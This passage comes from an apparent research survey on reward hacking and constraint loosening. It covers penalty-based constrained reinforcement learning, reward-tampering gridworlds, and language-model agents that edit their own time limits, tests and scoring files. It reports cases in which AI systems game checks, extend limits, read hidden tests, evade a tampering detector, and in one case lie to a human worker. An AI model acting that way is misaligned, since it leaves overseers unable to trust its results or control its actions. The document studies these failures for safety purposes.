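Resilient constrained learning assumes that the designer controls k, which sets the penalty for raising the cap. A program that could set k to zero could again raise the cap by any amount without penalty.

### What happens to the true objective

Loosening a limit does not always do harm. Wahi gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every solution correctly, so optimising it harder cannot lead to a worse choice. Wahi also shows that a method that can move further from its starting behaviour is not necessarily more prone to reward hacking. The proxy may score distant solutions accurately, and an exploit may lie close to the start. The harm depends on which solutions the proxy scores wrongly and whether the optimiser tends to select them.

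*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which harm is certain. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy's value.

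Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

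Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This result alone does not show that the person is worse off. The final state "may not even be suboptimal", as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put it, for example if the minimum is tolerable and the gains elsewhere are large. To guarantee harm they need two further conditions:

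- Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set, meaning a closed set that does not stretch to infinity.
- The minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. For any level of utility, however bad, there is some minimum below which optimising the proxy eventually takes the person to that level or lower.

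The compactness condition holds, for example, if each attribute uses resources at a rate that never falls below some positive amount, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the extra utility from a unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Then trading an omitted attribute for one in the proxy may raise utility at first but eventually lowers it.

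The limit in the trading example resembles the minimum of an omitted attribute. The backtest leaves out the cost of volatility, and the cap limits how much safety the program can give up for simulated return. Raising the cap lowers the minimum level of safety, and the program then moves to the new minimum. The resemblance is only loose, because the program chooses a single number and does not move resources between many attributes.

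Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when optimising an incomplete proxy helps. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy scores the others as the person would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This supports using fixed constraints, but the designer must constrain everything the proxy omits and usually lacks a complete list. They find a weaker guarantee for a robot that wastes no resources. If the proxy covers the attributes the person currently cares about most, small improvements in it also improve utility. The person must update the proxy or stop the robot before the changes become too large.

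Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy will leave the person worse off. Skalse and colleagues point out that this result depends on diminishing returns and rising costs. Their own theorem on hackable proxies covers every environment of the kind they study, but it shows only that hacking is possible.

Even a proxy with a small error can lead to a bad outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a terminal goal, worth a large reward M, and an instrumental goal, useful only as a means of reaching the terminal one. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal. An agent that goes on to the terminal goal gets M but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It gets more proxy reward on average by staying at the instrumental goal, so it never moves on.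 A rule against waiting there would prevent this, but an agent that could relax the rule would have a strong incentive to do so.

### When loosening is harmless

Suppose the firm was too cautious and set the cap at 0.1, where growth is only 0.18%. If the program raises the cap to 0.5, growth increases to 0.5%. The program makes the same kind of edit for the same reason as before, and the simulated return rises in both cases, but here the true objective rises too. Any new cap between 0.1 and 0.9 would increase growth.

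A penalty on loosening the cap cannot distinguish between these two cases. With the penalty now measured from the starting cap of 0.1, a k of 0.2 makes the program stop at exactly 0.5. But if the firm had correctly set the cap at 0.5, the same k would have let the program raise it to 0.9 and cut growth to 0.18%. A k of 0.8 does little damage when the cap is correct, but it lets the program raise the overcautious cap only to 0.2, where growth is 0.32%. To choose k well, the firm needs to know how far its cap is from the best one.

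Only part of the second of the five premises is a theorem that applies to every system: relaxing a limit cannot lower the best attainable proxy score if the new feasible set contains the old one. It is an empirical question whether the limit binds, whether the optimiser will find the edit, which limit determines its score, and what it gives up to make the edit. The results on self-modification and omitted attributes are also theorems, but they describe idealised agents and worlds, so applying them to a real system means checking their assumptions. The designer also has to measure whether U decreases in the region that opens up.

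Loosening a limit does not change the outcome if the limit was not excluding any solution with a better proxy score, or if a final check that the optimiser cannot alter still applies the original limit. A large penalty for loosening keeps the effect small, as long as the optimiser cannot change the penalty. Loosening helps only if the new solution is better on the true objective, and a higher proxy score cannot establish that.

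## Penalties and budgets in reinforcement learning

A standard method for training a reinforcement learning agent under a constraint is to penalise violations and adjust the penalty's weight during training. A separate rule, not the agent, sets the weight and raises it whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which gives each step a cost, and a budget d for the total cost of an episode. If J_R(π) is the return that policy π can expect and J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, the task is to

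maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the trading program, J_C could be average borrowing as a multiple of the firm's capital, with a budget of 1. The budget applies to the expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still borrow too much in some episodes.

Many methods replace this problem with a penalised one, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0.

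In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) describe how training alternates between two steps. One step changes the policy to raise L, and the other changes the weight λ to lower L. If the cost is over budget, a larger λ lowers L, so λ goes up. If the cost is under budget, λ goes down until it reaches zero. A designer can also keep λ fixed throughout, which Andam and colleagues treat as a special case of the same method.

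Here is one update with invented numbers. The trading policy returns 12% a year and borrows 1.4 times the firm's capital on average, against a budget of 1. The weight λ is 5, so each unit of borrowing takes 5 percentage points off the training score. Suppose that borrowing another 0.1 would add 0.4 points of return. It would also add 0.5 points of penalty, so the policy step reduces borrowing. The weight then changes by a step size, say 0.5, times the overspend:

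new λ = max(0, 5 + 0.5 × (1.4 − 1)) = 5.2.

If λ had started at 3, the penalty for the extra borrowing would have been only 0.3 points, and the policy would have borrowed more. Each round over budget would then have raised λ, until borrowing no longer produced a net gain.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of agents, calls this kind of update an idealised template because practical algorithms work from sampled estimates of the return and cost. With unlimited data, the method provably converges to the best policy within the budget, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can violate its constraints while the weight is still adapting, and that physical systems often need further safeguards. The weight can also oscillate, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement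 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to damp the oscillations.

### If the agent chose its own weight

The policy step usually trains the agent on reward minus λ times cost. It leaves out the term λd, which is the same for every policy. The agent's score is then

S(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ J_C(π).

Suppose the agent could choose λ as well as π. Costs are never negative, so for any policy, lowering the weight from λ to zero raises the score by λ J_C(π), or leaves it unchanged if the policy has no cost. An agent that maximises this score therefore does best with a weight of zero, which leaves it maximising the proxy with no constraint.

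Including the budget term in the score is no better. An agent that stays slightly under budget then earns a bonus of λ times the unspent amount. It could increase this bonus without limit by raising λ, and the trading return would hardly matter. The Lagrangian only works as intended if λ moves to lower the score that the policy is trying to raise.

Protecting λ is not enough if the agent can change the budget or the measurement checked against it. In the example above, suppose the program raises d from 1 to 3 and keeps borrowing 1.4. It is now 1.6 under budget, so the update rule cuts λ by 0.8 each round, and λ falls from 5 to zero in seven rounds. The program would get a similar result by under-reporting its borrowing.

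### CleaningGridWorld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a fixed penalty on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four cells and a bin in another. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and deliver it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. Each episode lasts 40 steps.

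The proxy is a sensor that counts cells that are empty or covered. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true objective is the number of units of dirt delivered to the bin. Covering a unit of dirt or picking it up raises the count by one, and delivering it adds nothing more.

Osei first checked that the sensor scored good and bad work about the same. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. A policy that always delivered scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average.

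Osei then trained two agents with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict the long-run score of each action. Both received small extra rewards for moving towards dirt or the bin, designed so that they provably do not change which policy is best. One agent trained on the sensor alone. The other also received a penalty of λ = 2 each time it covered dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Neither agent was trained on the true objective.

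| Final policy | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor count (proxy) | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered (true) | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Covering a cell adds 1 to the sensor count and incurs a penalty of λ, so it changes the training score by 1 − λ. Covering dirt therefore scores better than leaving it alone when λ is below 1, while at λ = 2 it lowers the score by 1.

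Discounting weakens the penalty for carrying dirt at the end of an episode. The agent discounts later rewards by 5% a step, so a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts as only about 0.98. An agent that picks up dirt at least 14 steps before the end therefore gains more from the pick-up than it loses by never delivering the dirt. Delivering it would score higher, but the network's input includes no clock, so the agent cannot tell when the episode is about to end.

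#### The accounting identity

Osei's main theoretical result relates the proxy, the true objective and the cost exactly. Here "proxy" means the increase in the sensor count over an episode, and "cost" means the number of penalised events. Each unit of dirt ends the episode in one of four ways:

| Outcome for one unit of dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
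| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up, still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the four units gives

proxy = true + cost.

The cost is therefore exactly the gap between what the sensor registers and what the robot achieved. If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, then

true ≥ proxy − K.

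This guarantee holds with certainty, but it is useful only when K is small. The proxy can rise by at most 4, so a cap of K = 4 guarantees only that the robot delivers at least zero units, which is true of any robot. With K = 0, every point on the sensor is a real delivery. Even then, a robot that does nothing satisfies the guarantee, because its proxy gain and true reward are both zero.

The identity holds only if the list of ways to fool the sensor is complete. Osei designed the environment, knew both exploits, and gave each a cost. If the robot could also fool the sensor by blocking its view, the proxy would rise with no matching cost and the guarantee would fail.

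#### Weaknesses of the study

The comparison between the two agents is uneven. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the unpenalised agent for 500. The penalised agent also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The penalty alone was apparently not enough to teach it to deliver. Osei did not train an agent on the demonstrations without the penalty, so the study cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations.

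Osei trained and scored both agents on a single layout and reports one final run for each. Some of the reported results also conflict. Osei says the penalised agent abandoned nothing, but reports its cost as 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. The sensor-only agent finished at 23, a gain of 3, but Osei's check of the identity gives a gain of 2.

Osei did not test the hard cap, but proposed that a later version could end the episode or disable an action once the agent reaches K violations. Disabling the rug would prevent further covering, but the robot could still be holding dirt at the last step. Ending the episode early could cause that violation.

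The study supports only the claim that a penalty above the break-even weight, together with demonstrations, replaced covering with some real cleaning in one small world. The agent could not change the weight, the cost or the sensor's code, so the study does not show what would happen if it could.

### Penalties that are too small

Osei could calculate the break-even weight because each covered cell was worth one point. In most searches, nobody knows how much a violation will add to the score. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose changes to a program and a search keeps the versions that score best. *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guidance page for AlphaEvolve users, lists the risk of "constraint penalty ignoring", in which a search may score higher by breaking a soft constraint, even after the penalty is deducted.

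Google Cloud advises raising the penalty weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. This instruction may change what the language model proposes, but it does not change how the evaluator scores a violation. A hard constraint in the evaluator would be more reliable.

The guidance also recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot access, and checking that the search has changed nothing outside the section it may edit. Google Cloud gives no figures for how often searches ignore penalties or how well its remedies work.

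### Budgets that move during training

Some methods loosen a budget by design. Under a strict budget, an agent may settle on a cautious policy that uses little of the budget but gets little reward, because every route to a better policy passes through policies that exceed the budget. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) starts with a budget looser than the designer wants and moves it towards the intended one during training.

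The algorithm alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. It first finds the highest reward within the current budget. It then finds the lowest cost that still achieves that reward, and this cost becomes the next budget. Suppose the budget is 40 and the agent reaches a reward of 20. If 33 is the lowest cost that still achieves 20, the budget drops to 33 and the search for reward resumes.

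This process may settle at a budget above or below the intended one. The algorithm then moves the budget a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the target. If the cost is too high, it also moves the agent to the nearest policy that meets the new budget. The agent's results affect the budget along the way, but the agent cannot change the target or the rule that returns the budget to it. In resilient constrained learning, by contrast, the optimiser may keep a looser limit if it accepts the penalty for loosening it.

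Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or drive in circles within a cost budget of 25. Their algorithm solves each stage with an existing method, interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), so the most informative comparison is with IPO under a constant budget. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Reward, moving budget | Cost, moving budget | Reward, IPO | Cost, IPO |
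|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.50 | 26.90 | 25.52 | 27.51 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.01 | 24.30 | 13.94 | 26.75 |
| PointGoal1 | 22.41 | 26.72 | 20.80 | 27.88 |
| PointCircle1 | 27.08 | 1.12 | 31.51 | 6.24 |

The moving budget gave a higher reward at a lower cost in three of the four tasks, but these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Its average cost was slightly over 25 in two tasks. In PointCircle1, it used almost none of its budget and got a lower reward than IPO. Ma and colleagues suggest that this task is too simple to benefit from the extra exploration.

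The results were clearer for a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. All methods met the constraints. The moving budget reached a normalised reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO and 0.86 for a version of IPO that tightened its budget on a preset schedule, so most of the gain came from adapting the budget to the agent's progress.

Loosening a limit during training can therefore help if the designer restores it before judging the result. The method suits simulation, where temporary violations do no harm. It assumes that the intended budget is right and that the agent cannot affect how the algorithm measures cost.

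### Early experiments on corrupted feedback

Researchers had already studied agents that could switch off a control or corrupt their own feedback. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for testing safety. In each, the agent learns from a visible reward, which is the proxy, while a hidden performance function represents the true objective.

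In one environment, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile that represents an operator's off switch. Half the time, the tile stops the agent and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can adjust this constraint by taking a few extra steps to press a button that disables the switch. Pressing the button earns the highest reward, but the designer wants the agent to ignore it.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on these environments. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden function wherever it differed from that reward. The researchers expected this, since neither agent had a mechanism for handling the difference.

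#### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection. In its three-dimensional world, an agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks on the floor stores its reward, so moving a block changes the reward the agent reads.

They describe the setting as a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. The supervisor gives true feedback, a corruption function may alter it depending on the state of the world, and the agent learns only from the result. The researchers score the agent on the true reward and measure tampering by how much the feedback it receives differs from the true feedback.

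An ordinary agent trained on this reward walked straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator left the blocks alone.

#### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method for this problem. At each step, a supervisor scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the agent takes. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and learns only from the supervisor's score for the other.

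Suppose pushing a block adds 100 to whatever score the agent reads next. In ordinary training, pushing the block earns the extra 100, so the agent learns to push. In decoupled training, the 100 goes to the action the agent asked about. Since the agent draws that action independently of the one it takes, the bonus favours no action on average, and only the supervisor's real preferences affect what the agent learns.

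The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the score whatever the agent asked about. If pushing the block raised only the scores for questions about pushing, the agent would again learn to push it.

In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

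| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval training removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Agents trained this way consider only the next step, so they tampered when a block was close by but did not go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one case to 6%, the rate at which it happened by accident when the channel was secure.

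The tampering penalty failed because the agent found violations that the detector did not measure, a problem that matters for any soft constraint. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty based on its output, and ended the episode when that output gave a probability of tampering above 50%. The detector missed no tampering by a separate agent. But an agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector, even though the penalty weight had not changed.

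Most of these figures are averages of only two training runs. The supervisor was a network that had learned from the true rewards through a secure channel, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's would be.

### Work since 2025

Later research extends these experiments to language models and more realistic supervisors. Like approval training, MONA has the agent consider only the next step and leaves long-term consequences to an overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the published result that MONA avoids the reward hacking that agents learn under ordinary training. The agent was less capable when the overseer's approval came from a learned model instead of a perfect source.

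In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and ran four language models from 2025 on them. In a tomato-watering task, where the agent can corrupt its own view of the plants, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. In the off-switch task, a Qwen model with a high hidden score had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, rather than accepting interruption on principle.

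The prompts did not tell the models what the task was, so some of these failures may come from confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps in a boat-racing task, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the best model's 48.42. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose but the hidden score did not improve, because the models settled on habits that earned reward before they found the safe strategy.

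#### Charging for a reset button

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) is the closest recent test of a penalty for tampering. An agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns reward for finishing and for reducing three simulated needs that grow over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents can also use an action that resets all three needs to zero.

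At each step, this extra reward equals the drop in total need, so over an episode it adds up to the need at the start minus the need at the end. The starting need is 0.75, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 this way, however often it presses reset. An agent can earn more by finishing the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the best solution earned at least 1.462, pressing reset once or twice on the way to the goal.

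The reset action still ruined training. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In another task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The agents kept acting almost at random rather than favouring the button, and in some settings they pressed it less often than random choice would. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop with a different reward, from 20 of 20 runs to 4 of 20.

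Metoyer then charged a fee for each press in one setting of the door task, with 20 runs at each price.

| Fee per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

In a simplified version of the task, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent would stop pressing once the fee passed about 0.011. At a fee of 0.01, it would press once and then reach the goal, but most trained agents failed. A fee based on an ideal agent's behaviour can therefore be far too low for an agent that is still learning. Metoyer had predicted that even 0.1 would be too low, and tested no fee between 0.01 and 0.1.

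The reset button changes the agent's reward, not a limit on its solutions, so the result applies only indirectly to adjustable constraints. It still weakens one assurance that a designer might take from the theory, because an agent with an easy way to alter its own reward signal may never learn the highest-scoring policy, even when that policy does the intended task. The fee worked in an experiment where Metoyer set it and the agent could not lower it.

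## Language-model agents that edit their own tests and limits

In the experiments on penalties and budgets, researchers set constraints that the agents could not change. Agents built on language models often have more freedom because they work by writing and running code, and a time limit, a test or a scoring program may be a file that they can edit.

### Documented cases

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early case of an agent changing a time limit. The system, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic collaborators, uses language models to propose machine learning research, run the experiments and write papers about them. When an experiment exceeded the time limit the researchers had set, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna,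 Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the system changed a two-hour limit to four hours.

A longer run does not make a result wrong, and a researcher might have agreed to four hours if asked. The limit protected the computing budget, which the system had no reason to save. The researchers ran the system with very little sandboxing (isolation that restricts what a program can reach) and advised others to sandbox it strictly. A later version wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine learning workshop, although *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) says the system's work does not consistently meet even workshop standards.

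*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own program, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In a side experiment, the researchers used it to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. Their checking code relied on markers to detect hallucinations. The agent removed the markers, so it got a high score without solving the problem. This kind of hacking was more common when the agent could see the checking functions.

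The main experiment, in which the system selected versions by their scores on fixed sets of programming tasks, went better. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The best version also solved 28.9% of the tasks on a different benchmark that had played no part in the selection, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that had only learned to exploit SWE-bench would probably not have improved on the other benchmark, so much of the gain seems to be real. An agent can therefore rewrite itself extensively and still get better at the intended task, at least when the tests that select its versions stay fixed.

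METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked its reward during testing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes the reported cases as involving timing or measurement. Thaman saw similar behaviour in his own tests of models on making programs run faster. In one case, a model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

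Agents have also obtained information they were not permitted to use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions in one task to find out about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Agents sometimes loosen their own constraints, but it is unclear from these cases how often. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system able to reach its goal by leaving its intended environment will do so, but they selected cases for being surprising. Accounts of such cases can also leave out how much people helped. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and carried out the model's commands, though the model came up with the lie that it had impaired vision.

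### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
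|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon.

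METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. As with the trading firm, the score had stopped being informative, so METR looked for other evidence, which the model had not influenced in the same way. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It cautions that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR may worry more if future models misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication,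 but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### How often agents exploit their tests

Thaman measured how often 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 used exploits. Each model worked in a sandbox on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task could be solved honestly, but the models could also take shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or skipping a required step. A program checked the logs for exploits, and a separate program outside the sandbox checked the answers.

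Every task came in a standard and a hard version. Both had the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls in the hard version, compared with 12 in the standard one.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
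| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be individually statistically significant. The overall rise fits the premise that an optimiser loosens a constraint when it gains more than it loses by doing so, because harder tasks take more effort to solve honestly, while the shortcut takes the same effort.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. Thaman takes the gap in reward hacking between the two models as strong evidence that this kind of training is associated with more reward hacking. However, the training procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

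Edits to tests or limits were a minority of the exploits. Skipping or faking required steps accounted for 31% and using leaked information for 24%. Tampering with tests or settings was one of four categories that made up the rest. But Thaman saw o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change constraints to succeed, especially on the hard tasks. Among models that display their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

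Thaman then made the tests harder to exploit by protecting the scoring files, restricting what agents could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Part of the fall in the exploit rate is mechanical, since an agent cannot copy answers from a folder it can no longer open. The stable success rate is more informative because it suggests that the models could solve most of these tasks without exploits. Both exploit rates come from the same detection rules, which could miss a new kind of exploit that the stricter setup encouraged.

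Other tests give far higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. The benchmark uses artificial data and three types of shortcut, so the figure applies only to those conditions. Together with Thaman's results, it shows that the rate depends strongly on the models and the test design.

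### Relaxing the problem or overriding the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can cheat by editing either one.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22. An honest answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model could also relax the problem by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or it could rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the answer passes the edited test. The true reward, which the model never receives in training, checks the expression against the original problem.

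When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models on the proxy reward, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained those other models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, because the researchers had kept every example that passed its test. Reinforcement learning then led some of the models to cheat almost all the time, although Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated.

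The researchers compared the methods of two models that cheated.

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning only | Examples, then reinforcement learning |
| Cheating rate | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Cheats that changed the target | 100% | 0% |
| Cheats that rewrote the test | 0% | 100% |

The smaller model moved the limit to fit an answer it could produce, as the trading program does when it raises its borrowing cap. The larger one replaced the measurement. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, some of which showed o4-mini altering the test. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show whether the examples caused the difference.

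The researchers tried several remedies on the larger model. One reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25 while failing earned zero, but an honest solution now earned more than cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. Every cheat involved editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files could detect it without judging the answer.

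Telling the model not to modify the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter of two such prompts reduced its true performance to zero. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best: cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. These remedies dealt with small models making obvious edits to two files, and they might not work against an agent that hides an exploit in a long series of changes.

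### Agents that write their own acceptance tests

In the Countdown task, the researchers wrote the original test and could always go back to it. Some self-improving agents instead write the tests used to judge whether their next version is better. Older systems of this kind relied on a person for that judgement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

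Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens without such a judge. They asked language models to write programs that play Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program, called the policy, and a set of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the agent read its code and test results, then submitted a new policy and new tests. The language model itself did not change.

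The self-score runs from 0 to 1 and is usually the share of its own tests that the policy passes. The true objective is the policy's average score in 30 hidden games, which the researchers used only for reporting. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently; for instance, a game might repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the one the policy chose.

#### Results without protection

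Guo and colleagues first ran seven models on five games, letting every new policy replace the old one. All 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final policies scored below random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game, but its policy for Seaquest scored 0, compared with 68.4 for random play.

The count of 15 makes the failures look more widespread than they were. Six were in Pong, where random play averages −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so those policies were only 0.3 points below random. Another four came from Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell below random play in all five games. That leaves five failures among the other six models.

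The self-scores are also hard to compare with game scores, because a policy could pass every test of whether it makes legal moves and still play badly. The agents could not see how the hidden games differed from the ones they tested on, so even careful tests might have missed some problems. High self-scores were a poor indicator of how well a policy played, but the results do not show that the agents got those scores by making their tests easier.

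Guo and colleagues distinguish between an agent that never finds a good policy and one that finds a good policy but later overwrites it with a bad one. A rule for accepting new versions can directly prevent only the overwriting.

#### Six acceptance rules in Breakout

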